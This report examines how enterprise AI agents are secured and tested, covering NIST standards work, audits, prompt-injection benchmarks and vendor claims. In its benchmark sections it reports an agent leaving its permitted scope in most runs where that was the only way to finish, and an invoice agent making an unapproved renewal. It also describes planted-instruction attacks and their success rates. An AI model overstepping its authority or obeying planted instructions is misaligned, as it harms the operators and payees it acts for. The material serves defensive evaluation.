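NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected it to focus on security controls, identity, interoperability and testing. The initiative's outputs don't bind companies, but Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement rules and regulators' expectations.

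The names of these projects changed after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. A NIST page about "SI agents" therefore covers the same products as an older page about AI agents.

In January, NIST requested comments on agent security, and in May it published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the analysis, commenters widely agreed that agents bring novel threats, that security concerns hold back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting. AI 800-5 summarizes commenters' views and contains no requirements for vendors to comply with.

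NIST began its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al.). The paper proposes a project to apply existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, to agents. The project would build examples from commercial products in a laboratory and publish a practice guide. It would start with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

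The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk listed for 10 November. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has released a summary of the comments, but in November its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still gave the project's status as "Soliciting Comments".

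NIST has published blog posts on the subject, most recently Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) on 27 October. On 15 September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and companies can use these now.

The most specific requirements should eventually come from control overlays. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select and modify controls, add guidance, and set values that the controls leave open. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October.

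NIST plans control overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents working together. It had not published a draft of either agent overlay by 20 October, when it last updated its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The only draft text on that page is a January outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, such as software that screens job applicants.

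In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to combine the two agent overlays in the last volume of the series and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. It aimed to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but neither was on the project page in October. A vendor that claims to meet NIST's agent overlay is therefore referring to a document NIST hasn't published. Even a finished overlay would be optional, since NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like.

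### From a principle to a pass mark

Least privilege shows how much work lies between a standard's wording and a test that an agent can fail.

| Level | Wording | How someone could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A program should have only the privileges its job requires | People can argue about what the job requires |
| Control AC-6 in SP 800-53 | Allow only the access that users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", need for assigned tasks | An assessor judges that some access is unnecessary |
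| NIST's January commentary on AC-6 | Identify the minimum access rights for users, services and models, and consider giving services their own identities | The organisation never identified the rights |
| A company's rule | The invoice agent may read invoices and purchase orders, and pay approved vendors up to $5,000 against an open purchase order | The agent can do anything else |
| A test | Attempt 40 forbidden calls and 10 permitted ones with the agent's credentials | Any forbidden call succeeds, or any permitted call fails |

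As written, AC-6 already covers agents, because an agent working for Maria is a process acting on behalf of a user. The January commentary, though written for predictive AI, confirms this by listing AI agents among the identities that least privilege covers. But neither text specifies what access an invoice agent needs, so the company has to write its own rule.

The 40 forbidden calls could be ten attempts each to read payroll records, pay an unapproved vendor, exceed the limit and pay without a purchase order. The $900 renewal belongs in the last group. Testers should send the calls directly to the gateway or payment system instead of asking the agent to make them. Otherwise the agent might decline to make a forbidden call, and the test would pass even if the rule were missing.

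This test shows that the limits work but not that they are as tight as they could be. Suppose the agent can also edit vendors' records, a permission left over from an old project. If the company's rule allows such edits, the agent will pass all 50 calls despite having a permission it doesn't need.

To find unnecessary permissions, the company can remove the agent's permissions one at a time in a test environment and rerun its normal tasks. The agent passes if it needs each of its permissions for at least one task. Here the agent can still pay every invoice without permission to edit vendors' records, so it fails until someone removes that permission.

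The second test requires a complete list of tasks. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable", and NIST hasn't yet published an answer. A company can list an invoice agent's tasks fairly easily but would struggle to do so for a general assistant that helps with whatever employees ask.

### What auditors examine

SOC 2 is a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1 is a standard for agents launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also deals in insurance for agents.

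| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the audit examines | Design of the vendor's controls | Design and operation of those controls | The organisation's system for managing AI | Controls for a particular agent product |
| Period | One date | Usually three to twelve months | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | One-year certificate with tests at least every three months |
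| Sampling | Documents and settings on that date | Records from the period | Selected processes and records | Records, plus test prompts and attacks |
| Does it test agents' behaviour? | No | Only if a listed control calls for it | Not as part of the audit | Yes |

A SOC 2 audit always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. The vendor also writes the description of the system that the auditor examines, so a report on a cloud company may omit its agent platform, or cover the platform but exclude the outside provider that runs the model.

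The period a Type II report covers matters because agent products are so new. AWS made AgentCore's policy feature generally available on 3 March 2026, so a report for the year to 31 March would cover the generally available feature for at most about four weeks.

For controls that people carry out, auditors check a sample of actions from the audit period. Suppose administrators changed agents' permissions 400 times and four changes lacked approval. An auditor who checked 25 changes at random would have a 77% chance of finding none of the four. For an automated control, auditors often test one example and then check that nobody changed the control without permission. This works well for a payment limit but badly for a content filter, because an auditor who sees one attack blocked learns little about how many others would get through.

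SOC 2's criteria don't require the auditor to attack an agent or watch it work. The vendor could list a control such as "we test the agent against prompt injection every month", but the auditor might only confirm that the tests took place and that someone followed up on the results. A buyer should also read the part of the report that lists controls customers must operate themselves. If a limit on the agent's payments is on that list, the audit doesn't show that the customer has turned it on.

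ISO/IEC 42001 is broader and less concerned with the product itself. Auditors check whether the organisation has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses its risks and effects, and corrects problems it finds. The standard lists 38 controls, and an organisation can exclude some of them if it explains why. A certificate may cover only one subsidiary or product line. It is useful evidence that someone will take responsibility when an agent goes wrong, but a certified company can still sell an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an invoice.

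AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what buyers want to know. Its 2025 version required outside specialists to test agents at least quarterly for resistance to attacks, harmful or false answers, and unsafe tool calls. AIUC revises the standard frequently, so a buyer should ask which version the vendor met. The buyer should also ask which version of the agent the testers used, what they tried and how often the agent failed. AIUC has a commercial interest in wide adoption of its certificate, but an insurer that pays when certified agents cause losses has a reason to make the tests demanding.

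Any of these audits could miss the renewal. Testers under AIUC-1 might include a similar case among their tool calls, but only if someone had already decided that the agent shouldn't renew subscriptions.

### Adapt the old standards or write new ones

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest of more than 80 comments on agent security, reports that "the single most common position" was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks. It names Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi among the supporters. Large vendors would benefit, since they have already built products and compliance programmes around those frameworks.

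The case for adapting existing standards is strongest for identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August, describes companies giving agents shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad access. Security teams have fought these practices for decades, and standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE already offer better alternatives. According to the post, these standards must still evolve, for example to narrow an agent's authority each time it passes work to another agent.

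Aegis Labs (2026), a little-known developer of its own agent specifications, disagrees. It told NCCoE that systems designed for people and service accounts don't fit agents well, because it considers agents a third class of actor that needs a new authorisation model. A reader commenting on the NIST post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access.

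The renewal partly supports this objection, since the agent had permission to pay that vendor. But the purchase-order rule that would have stopped it is ordinary access control, and a new class of identity wouldn't have helped the company decide what counts as a new commitment. Docusign gave NIST a larger example of the same problem, in which a $1 million renewal goes through without a checkpoint. Wallsten and Oh Lam list it among the arguments for requiring human approval of consequential actions.

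Existing standards fit incidents less well. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that current definitions don't suit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduced the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

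The renewal might qualify as a control incident, although $900 may not be significant enough. A payment caused by a prompt injection wouldn't qualify, because the definition excludes actions directed by an attacker. The agencies added the control incident category to an incident process drawn from existing NIST guidance.

NIST's January outline for predictive AI is more cautious. Its sample text for 11 controls adds explanation to all of them and fills in a blank for one, but doesn't change any requirements. If NIST treats agents the same way, assessors will have better advice but the same requirements. That would probably be enough for identities, tokens and network boundaries. Content filters need more, such as a maximum rate of missed attacks on a stated set of tests, because their verdicts can vary.

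Early choices may also be hard to reverse. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses for agent identity will become the default for every other firm, and that voluntary standards tend to be used in negligence cases, government contracts and insurance. NIST could reduce this risk by standardising tests before designs. A requirement that all 40 forbidden calls fail would apply equally to an agent with an Entra identity, a SPIFFE credential or a new type of credential that a small developer has yet to invent.

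## How the controls are tested

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) write in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* that companies buy agent platforms based largely on vendors' demonstrations. Their November study describes how a global bank compared ten platforms from such demonstrations, and why the scores are weak evidence about the platforms' controls.

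### Ten platforms at a global bank

The bank's innovation laboratory had vendors demonstrate their platforms on three workloads. In the first, agents analysed counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a deal fails to pay. In the second, they answered questions using retrieved documents, and in the third, they automated a multi-step process. A panel of technologists, subject experts and business staff scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions: reflection (whether an agent finds and corrects its own errors), tool use, memory, planning, coordination among agents, ease of use, support for open protocols, measured performance, and evaluation and explainability.

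Evaluation and explainability is the dimension closest to auditability. It covers a platform's means of monitoring, evaluating and explaining what its agents do.

| Tier | Platform | Total (out of 90) | Evaluation and explainability (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H2O.ai | 69.2 | 8.44 |
| 1 | Google | 67.1 | 7.00 |
| 1 | Microsoft | 63.0 | 7.00 |
| 1 | Writer | 63.0 | 6.43 |
| 1 | Letta | 61.7 | 6.29 |
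| 2 | Glean | 43.0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | CrewAI | 41.6 | 4.50 |
| 2 | UiPath | 41.4 | 4.20 |
| 3 | Portia AI | 37.0 | 2.33 |
| 3 | Squid AI | 32.0 | 3.50 |

A gap of 18.7 points separates the first tier from the second, and the tiers stayed the same when the researchers gave evaluation and explainability double weight. The ten vendors did not include Amazon, Salesforce or OpenAI.

The bank helped vendors prepare, so the panel saw what each platform could do with assistance. On the credit-risk workload, the panel judged how well each platform adapted to the subject, not whether its answers were correct. The vendors supplied the cost and speed figures. The comparison included no adversarial testing, such as planting instructions in a document or trying to make an agent exceed its permissions. H2O.ai's score of 8.44 therefore means that the panel liked the monitoring tools it saw, not that the records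 are complete or that any limit on the agents works.

Ali and colleagues also found a problem in the scores. They calculated a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98, and this statistic approaches 1 as scores on different questions rise and fall together. In the published scores, the variance of the platforms' totals is about 198. If the nine dimensions had varied independently, it would be close to the sum of their separate variances, which is about 26.

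```
alpha = (9 / 8) × (1 − 26 / 198) ≈ 0.98
```

A high alpha is desirable when a survey's questions all measure one thing, but this panel was supposed to measure nine. Eight of the nine dimensions had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total, even though some of them, such as memory and support for open protocols, have little to do with each other. Ease of use was the exception, at 0.66. The researchers conclude that the panel measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine". They suspect a halo effect, in which raters who like a demonstration score it highly on everything.

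Some of the agreement may be real, since a large vendor could well be better than a start-up on most dimensions. The bank didn't keep individual raters' scores, so nobody can separate the two explanations. But Portia AI's result supports the halo explanation. It had the lowest score for evaluation and explainability, although its documentation describes hooks that run before and after each tool call and a tool for evaluating agents. The researchers think the demonstration probably didn't show these features. Raters who rely on a demonstration can therefore miss controls that exist, as well as overrate controls that don't work.

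The ranking based on these scores is also out of date. Since the demonstrations, Microsoft has unified the separate toolkits it showed, and CrewAI has introduced a new memory system.

### Gates before scores

As a remedy, Ali and colleagues propose testing six controls before scoring a platform, and excluding any platform that fails one. These gates are correct authorisation, complete audit traces, resistance to prompt injection, data residency, a policy for human approval, and minimum reliability.

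To calculate the score, the company rescales each dimension's average, *s*, to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies each result by a weight chosen for the workload. The nine weights add up to 1.

```
x = (s − 1) / 9
score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + w9·x9
```

The company picks the platform with the highest score among those that pass every gate and stay within its limits on cost and delay. Here is an invented example with equal weights.

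| Platform | Average rating | Score | Authorisation gate | Other five gates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 0.80 | Fails: the invoice agent can open payroll records | Passes | Excluded |
| B | 6.4 | 0.60 | Passes | Passes | Chosen |
| C | 5.5 | 0.50 | Passes | Passes | Second |

Adding authorisation as a tenth dimension wouldn't have the same effect. Even if A scored 1 for authorisation and B scored 10, A's average would be 7.48 and B's 6.76, so the company would buy A even though it exposes the company's payroll.

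The method is still a proposal, since the bank's own comparison covered only capability. None of the six gates checks whether the company can stop an agent and withdraw its authority, so a buyer should add a seventh that does.

Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. Complete audit traces and correct authorisation are fairly easy to define, but "resistance to prompt injection" depends on which attacks the testers try and how often. Ali and colleagues set an acceptable rate of zero for irreversible actions outside an agent's permitted scope. A company can require that no such action occurs during testing, but no finite number of tests can prove that the true rate is zero.

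### What repeated runs can show

A model's output varies, and an agent may handle an invoice correctly once and get the same one wrong the next time. So Ali and colleagues want testers to repeat each task and report pass^k, the probability that *k* independent runs all succeed. If an agent succeeds on 95% of runs, its chance of succeeding ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to succeed on about 99.5% of runs.

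Testers should calculate an agent's success rate separately for each task. Suppose an agent handles 20 equally common kinds of invoice, and always gets 19 of them right and the twentieth wrong. Its average is 95%, but the company can fix the problem by sending the twentieth kind to a person. The company can't use that fix for an agent that fails 5% of the time on every kind, although its average is the same.

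The measured success rate is uncertain. Ali and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which gives a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the results. If an agent succeeds in 95 of 100 runs, the 95% interval is about 89% to 98%. The chance of ten successes in a row could then be from about 31% to 80%.

When a test produces no failures, the upper end of the interval for the failure rate has a simple formula, where *n* is the number of runs:

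```
upper bound = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)
```

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% |

An agent can pass a hundred test runs without an error and still have a failure rate of 3.7%, which would mean about 15 mistakes a day if it handled 400 invoices daily. Deterministic controls give the same result each time for the same call, so testers should try different calls instead of repeating the same one.

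The interval also assumes that the test runs resemble the agent's future work. An attacker can break that assumption by trying again whenever an attack fails. CAISI, a centre at NIST that evaluates AI systems, measured the effect on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, according to CAISI's January 2025 post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

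With an independent 57% chance of success on every attempt, all five tasks would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts. The average success rate reached only 80%, which suggests that some tasks kept failing while others succeeded quickly. CAISI advises looking at results for each task as well as the average, partly because sending a harmless email matters much less than sending out a user's files.

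### What attackers achieved against 13 models

Public competitions test agents against many motivated attackers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with support from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. CAISI contributed to the analysis methods. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

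Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was 4.8% against agents that called tools, 3.1% against those that operated a computer screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

A model with a low attack success rate per attempt can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A buyer should therefore ask for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

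These rates don't predict how often attacks on a company's agent will succeed. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they needed to cause, and real attackers rarely know that much. Participants also chose where to spend their time, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Their team includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

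More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that users can consider such comparisons when choosing a model. However, switching models may not help much against the best attacks. When the researchers reran the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models.

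An earlier competition, in March and April 2025, covered 22 models and allowed both planted attacks and attacks typed directly into the chat. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attacks and more than 60,000 violations of the agents' policies.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Reflection AI's report on its first open-weight model, Gray Swan held further rounds of the newer competition up to August 2026. Gray Swan is also running a three-week bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, which should give a better idea of how commercial products perform.

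### AgentDojo and its successors

For a time, the usual automated test was AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat systems and plants malicious instructions in what the agent reads. CAISI showed its main weakness early, which is that a model that resists existing attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones developed for it. Against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

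Several current models resist AgentDojo's standard attack almost completely. Reflection AI ran the tasks in its own harness, with 949 attacks on each of eleven models. None of the attacks succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3, but 32.5% did against GPT-OSS-120B and 43.4% against Inkling 1T. The test can therefore still identify weak models but can't rank the strong ones. Reflection AI warns that 0% means only that it saw no successes in these runs. If the runs were independent, the Wilson upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%, and it would apply only to one fixed attack.

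Fixed test sets tend to make defences look stronger than they are, because a defence can learn to recognise attacks that never change. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *AutoDojo* when they tested ten defences on five models.

Newer benchmarks try to make both the work and the attacks more realistic. *AgentDyn*, from February 2026, has open-ended tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it learns more. *AutoDojo*, from June, builds on both earlier benchmarks and adapts its attacks to the agent and its defences. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request named no action and left the agent to follow whatever it read, as "deal with whatever is in my inbox" would. Testers should use requests as vague as the ones employees actually write.

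### Testing a model, a control or a deployment

When asked about its platform, a vendor may cite a test result for its model instead. Tests of the two are easy to confuse because both can report an attack success rate.

| What is under test | What the testers compare | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Different models in the same harness | Whether the platform's controls would have stopped the attacks |
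| Control | The same model with the control off and on | Whether the control works with other models, and whether the customer has turned it on |
| Configured deployment | The agent's behaviour with the company's own requirements | How other agents, or later versions of this one, will behave |

OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 is an example of a model test. The Sol version failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of those that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second figure matters more for an invoice agent, since strangers can send it invoices but can't type into Maria's chat. Neither figure reflects the company's payment rules.

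Developers are hard to compare because they publish different tests. VentureBeat reviewed safety documents available in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic had published results for planted instructions on four types of agent, OpenAI and Meta on one each, and Google on none for its Gemini 3 models.

Reflection AI also tested a control by running the same models with and without a short policy in the harness's instructions. Under the policy, the agent must treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. The table shows attack success rates for four of the eleven models on Reflection AI's versions of the two benchmarks.

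| Model | AgentDojo tasks, policy off | AgentDojo tasks, policy on | AgentDyn tasks, policy off | AgentDyn tasks, policy on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

Testers can learn almost nothing about the policy from Kimi K3's results, because hardly any attacks succeeded without it. To learn whether a control works, they need a model that fails without it. The results for GPT-OSS-120B and Inkling 1T also show that the same control can work much better with one model than with another, so a company that changes its model has to repeat the test.

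The policy helped far more than the prompt warning did in the study by Aljumaily and colleagues, perhaps because these models are much larger and follow instructions better. It is still an instruction that the model can ignore, and Reflection AI tested it against only one fixed attack. Gray Swan tested Beam in other harnesses with an automated attacker that could try up to 200 times per scenario. Single attempts with planted instructions rarely worked, but the attacker could usually find one that did. The policy is easy to add and worth using, but it shouldn't count towards passing a gate.

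A deployment can fail even when its model and its controls have both done well in tests. In April, for example, Foundry's filter for tool results didn't cover MCP servers, so even if the filter had scored well in tests, it would not have checked results from an invoice tool connected through MCP. A company using that tool would find the gap only by testing its own set-up.

### A test for each trust property

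A company should test a copy of its deployment with the same settings and permissions, connected to a payment system that moves no real money. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent proposal for evaluating enterprise agents, lists what to record for each attempted action, including whose authority applied at the time, which condition passed or failed, and what the system did. Sure also recommends repeating an action after changing one of those conditions. This works well for authorisation probes, which test least privilege. Testers start with a payment that the rules allow and change one condition at a time.

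| Change to a permitted payment of $4,000 | Expected result |
|---|---|
| None | Paid |
| The token belongs to someone in marketing | Refused |
| The approval names a different invoice | Refused |
| The agent has already used the approval | Refused |
| The approval service is offline | Held or refused |
| Maria left accounts payable this morning | Refused, within whatever delay the company accepts |

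The first row matters as much as the others, because a payment system that is simply broken would refuse everything and appear secure.

To test content screening and containment, testers write a harmless instruction, such as sending a dummy file to an address they control, and plant it in an invoice, an email, a tool's description and the agent's saved memory. They record separately whether the filter flagged the text, whether the model requested the tool call to send the file, and whether the file arrived. Then they make the same call themselves, without the model, using the agent's credentials. If the file arrives, containment has failed, and the company has been relying on the filter and the model to prevent such transfers.

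Testers also need to check that the agent can still do its job, because an agent that does very little is hard to misuse. In Reflection AI's tests, only 4.6% of attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded on the AgentDyn tasks with the policy off, but the model completed just 21.7% of those tasks when it wasn't under attack.

Trace reconstruction tests auditability and attribution. One tester runs 20 tasks and keeps a private list of what happened. The tasks include a refused payment, a failed call and a job that one agent passes to another. A colleague who sees only the logs has to work out who made each request, which agent acted, which version of the rules applied and what changed. Any missing or wrong answer is a failure. The private list is essential because a trace can look complete even when an action is missing. The variety of tasks matters more than the number, because records often go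 missing due to a setting, such as Copilot Studio's limit on the length of an agent's name. The testers also try to delete a record with the agent's own credentials.

A company can test revocability with the drill described earlier, stopping the agent mid-batch and timing how long its old token still works. Testers should repeat the drill with a second agent that received a token from the first, and with a scheduled job that could restart the agent. The result is the longest delay rather than the average, because an attacker would use the route that takes longest to close.

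The subscription renewal needs its own test because a benchmark of planted instructions always involves an attacker. Gray Swan's benchmark comes closer to testing this case, with tasks that an agent can finish either honestly or by crossing a stated line. In a hacking exercise, Beam stayed within its permitted scope in all five runs when it could finish that way, but left it in four of five runs when leaving was the only way to finish. With so few runs, the Wilson intervals for the two rates overlap slightly, but the pattern suggests testing agents on tasks they can't finish within the rules.

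To test the invoice agent, testers could leave the warning about the lapsing subscription in its inbox, provide no purchase order and ask it to clear the day's invoices. If the gateway requires a purchase order, a single direct call without one shows whether the gateway blocks the renewal. If the company relies on the model's judgement, even 100 runs without a renewal would leave an upper bound of 3.7% on the renewal rate.

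## Whether vendor documents support the claims

Few companies can test every platform they consider, so most start with the vendors' published documents. Product pages and technical references often describe the same control differently, and buyers can learn a lot by comparing them.

The buyer first copies a marketing claim word for word, records the date of the page, and restates the claim as a trust property. For example, "intercepts every tool call" becomes "no payment request reaches the payment system without a verdict from the policy engine". One payment without a verdict would disprove that. A phrase like "enterprise-grade security" can't be restated this way, so the buyer doesn't grade it.

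Next, the buyer looks for four kinds of evidence: an explanation of how the control works, a statement of its limits, a published test, and confirmation from someone outside the vendor. The grade reflects the strongest kind available.

| Grade | What exists |
|---|---|
| Asserted | Only the claim |
| Described | An explanation of how the control works |
| Bounded | Conditions under which the control does not apply |
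| Tested | A published test of this property, with its results |
| Confirmed | An outsider's test that could have proved the property false and did not |

The buyer should judge the claim's wording separately from the documentation behind it. A single score for both could make a vendor that documents a control's limits look worse than one that documents nothing, because the documented limits may contradict the vendor's own marketing.

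### Microsoft: "the same identity-driven protections"

According to Microsoft's overview of Entra Agent ID, agents get "the same identity-driven protections as users and workloads". The overview lists adaptive access policies, real-time risk detection, lifecycle management and network-level controls, and adds that Entra logs all agent authentication and activity. The page is undated, but the wording was the same in June 2026 and in a Microsoft copy for China from September.

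This means that a company can protect its invoice agent with any Entra protection it could apply to an employee or an ordinary program, so a single missing protection would disprove the claim.

Farooque (2026), a Microsoft employee, wrote in *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra*, a 27 January post on Microsoft's community site, that agents had "very limited controls" compared with users and workloads. Conditional Access, the engine that decides whether Entra issues a token, could only block an agent or let it through. Farooque named ten controls that didn't work for agents, including multi-factor sign-in, device checks, location conditions and session limits.

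Entra Agent ID was still in preview at the time. When it became generally available, Microsoft said the release had "comprehensive security controls". The table compares Farooque's January list with the June version of Microsoft's undated page *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies*. The table's last column covers the user accounts that some agents have for mailboxes and chat.

| Control | People | Agent identities, January | Agent identities, June | Agents' user accounts, June |
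|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Act on a risk rating | Yes | Preview | Preview | Preview |
| Multi-factor sign-in | Yes | No | No | No |
| Require a compliant device | Yes | No | No | Preview, on managed computers |
| Check the network | Yes | No | No | Preview, on computers with Microsoft's network client |

Two of the ten missing controls had therefore arrived in preview, but only for agents' user accounts. As recently as 5 June, Microsoft listed blocking as the only option for those accounts. Neither control applied to an invoice agent that runs in the cloud under its own identity.

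Some of these gaps are reasonable, since an agent can't approve a sign-in on a phone and may have no device to check. The gap between agents and workloads is harder to defend. Entra can block an ordinary program that signs in from outside a company's approved network addresses, but in June Microsoft listed risk as the only condition for agent identities. By 23 November, Microsoft's documentation for China no longer labelled the option to select agents in a policy as a preview, but its example policy for autonomous agents still blocked them.

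The claim of real-time risk detection was also doubtful. In May, Microsoft listed six signs that an agent might be compromised, such as a spike in sign-ins or an attempt to reach unfamiliar resources. All six detections were "offline", which means Entra runs them after the sign-in. An attacker posing as the invoice agent could get a token and use it before Entra raised an alert.

Microsoft rewrote that page on 17 June and dropped its preview label, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a daily report from Entra Diff. The new text describes a learning mode that suppresses alerts about unusual behaviour until an agent has enough history, while a separate detection covers clearly malicious activity. Entra Diff also records that Microsoft's Conditional Access overview now mentions "real-time risk" information, so some detections may now run during sign-in. A buyer should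 ask which ones.

Microsoft warns that a compromised agent can keep its access "indefinitely" after Entra flags it, unless a policy acts on the risk.

When an agent acts on behalf of an employee, Entra attributes the risk to the employee. According to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, this lets the company deal with a compromised user session without cutting off the agent for everyone else. That makes sense if someone has stolen the employee's login. But if a planted instruction makes the agent misbehave, the alert points to the employee and the agent stays available to their colleagues.

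The claim about logging is also too broad, because Entra has no sign-in to log when an agent uses an API key. Small companies could easily miss Microsoft's note that Conditional Access policies don't apply while a company uses security defaults, the preset protections for customers who haven't written their own policies.

Microsoft also changed the licensing conditions without changing the claim. In June, it listed existing Entra licences as enough for most of these features, but by September it required Agent 365 for them. The September copy also no longer linked to pages on risk detection or network controls, perhaps because the Chinese service doesn't offer those features.

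Datadog Security Labs found that agent identities can't hold many high-risk permissions that ordinary programs can, although some privileged ones are still available to them. "The same" is therefore inaccurate, because agents are more restricted than ordinary programs in this respect and less restricted in others.

As worded, Microsoft's claim doesn't hold, and a buyer who relied on it would expect controls that don't exist. Microsoft could reply that it meant the same families of protection, adapted to agents, which is closer to the truth. The claim's grade is Bounded because Microsoft documents the limits in detail and kept a public list of known gaps during the preview. An accurate version would say that a company can block an agent identity from getting Entra tokens, either always or when Microsoft rates the identity as risky.

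### Amazon: "every tool call"

On 2 December 2025, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) that AgentCore's policy feature would "intercept every tool call in real time" to ensure that agents stay within defined boundaries "without slowing down". The notice says that the feature works with AgentCore's gateway, but doesn't say that it covers only calls that pass through the gateway.

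AWS is more precise in a longer post from the same launch, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, and in its current documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

| Date | Document | What the feature intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | Preview notice (AWS) | "every tool call" |
| December 2025 | Launch post (AWS) | "AgentCore Gateway tool calls" |
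| 3 March 2026 | Notice of general availability (AWS) | "agent-tool traffic" |
| May 2026 | Security blog (AWS) | "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway" |
| Undated, as of 27 November 2026 | Documentation (AWS) | "all agent traffic through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateways" |

The difference matters because an agent's code may be able to bypass the gateway, and a developer might have connected a tool without routing it through the gateway. AWS calls the gateway "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent" in its May post, but this is true only if the customer has blocked the other routes to the agent's tools.

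Intercepting an action also doesn't guarantee that a refusal will block it. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* requires customers who attach a set of rules to a gateway to choose either ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY mode. In LOG_ONLY mode, AWS could truthfully say that it intercepted an $8,000 payment even though the payment went through.

The claim therefore depends on three conditions:

- The call goes through the gateway.
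- The gateway has a policy engine attached, in ENFORCE mode.
- The rules refuse what the company wants refused.

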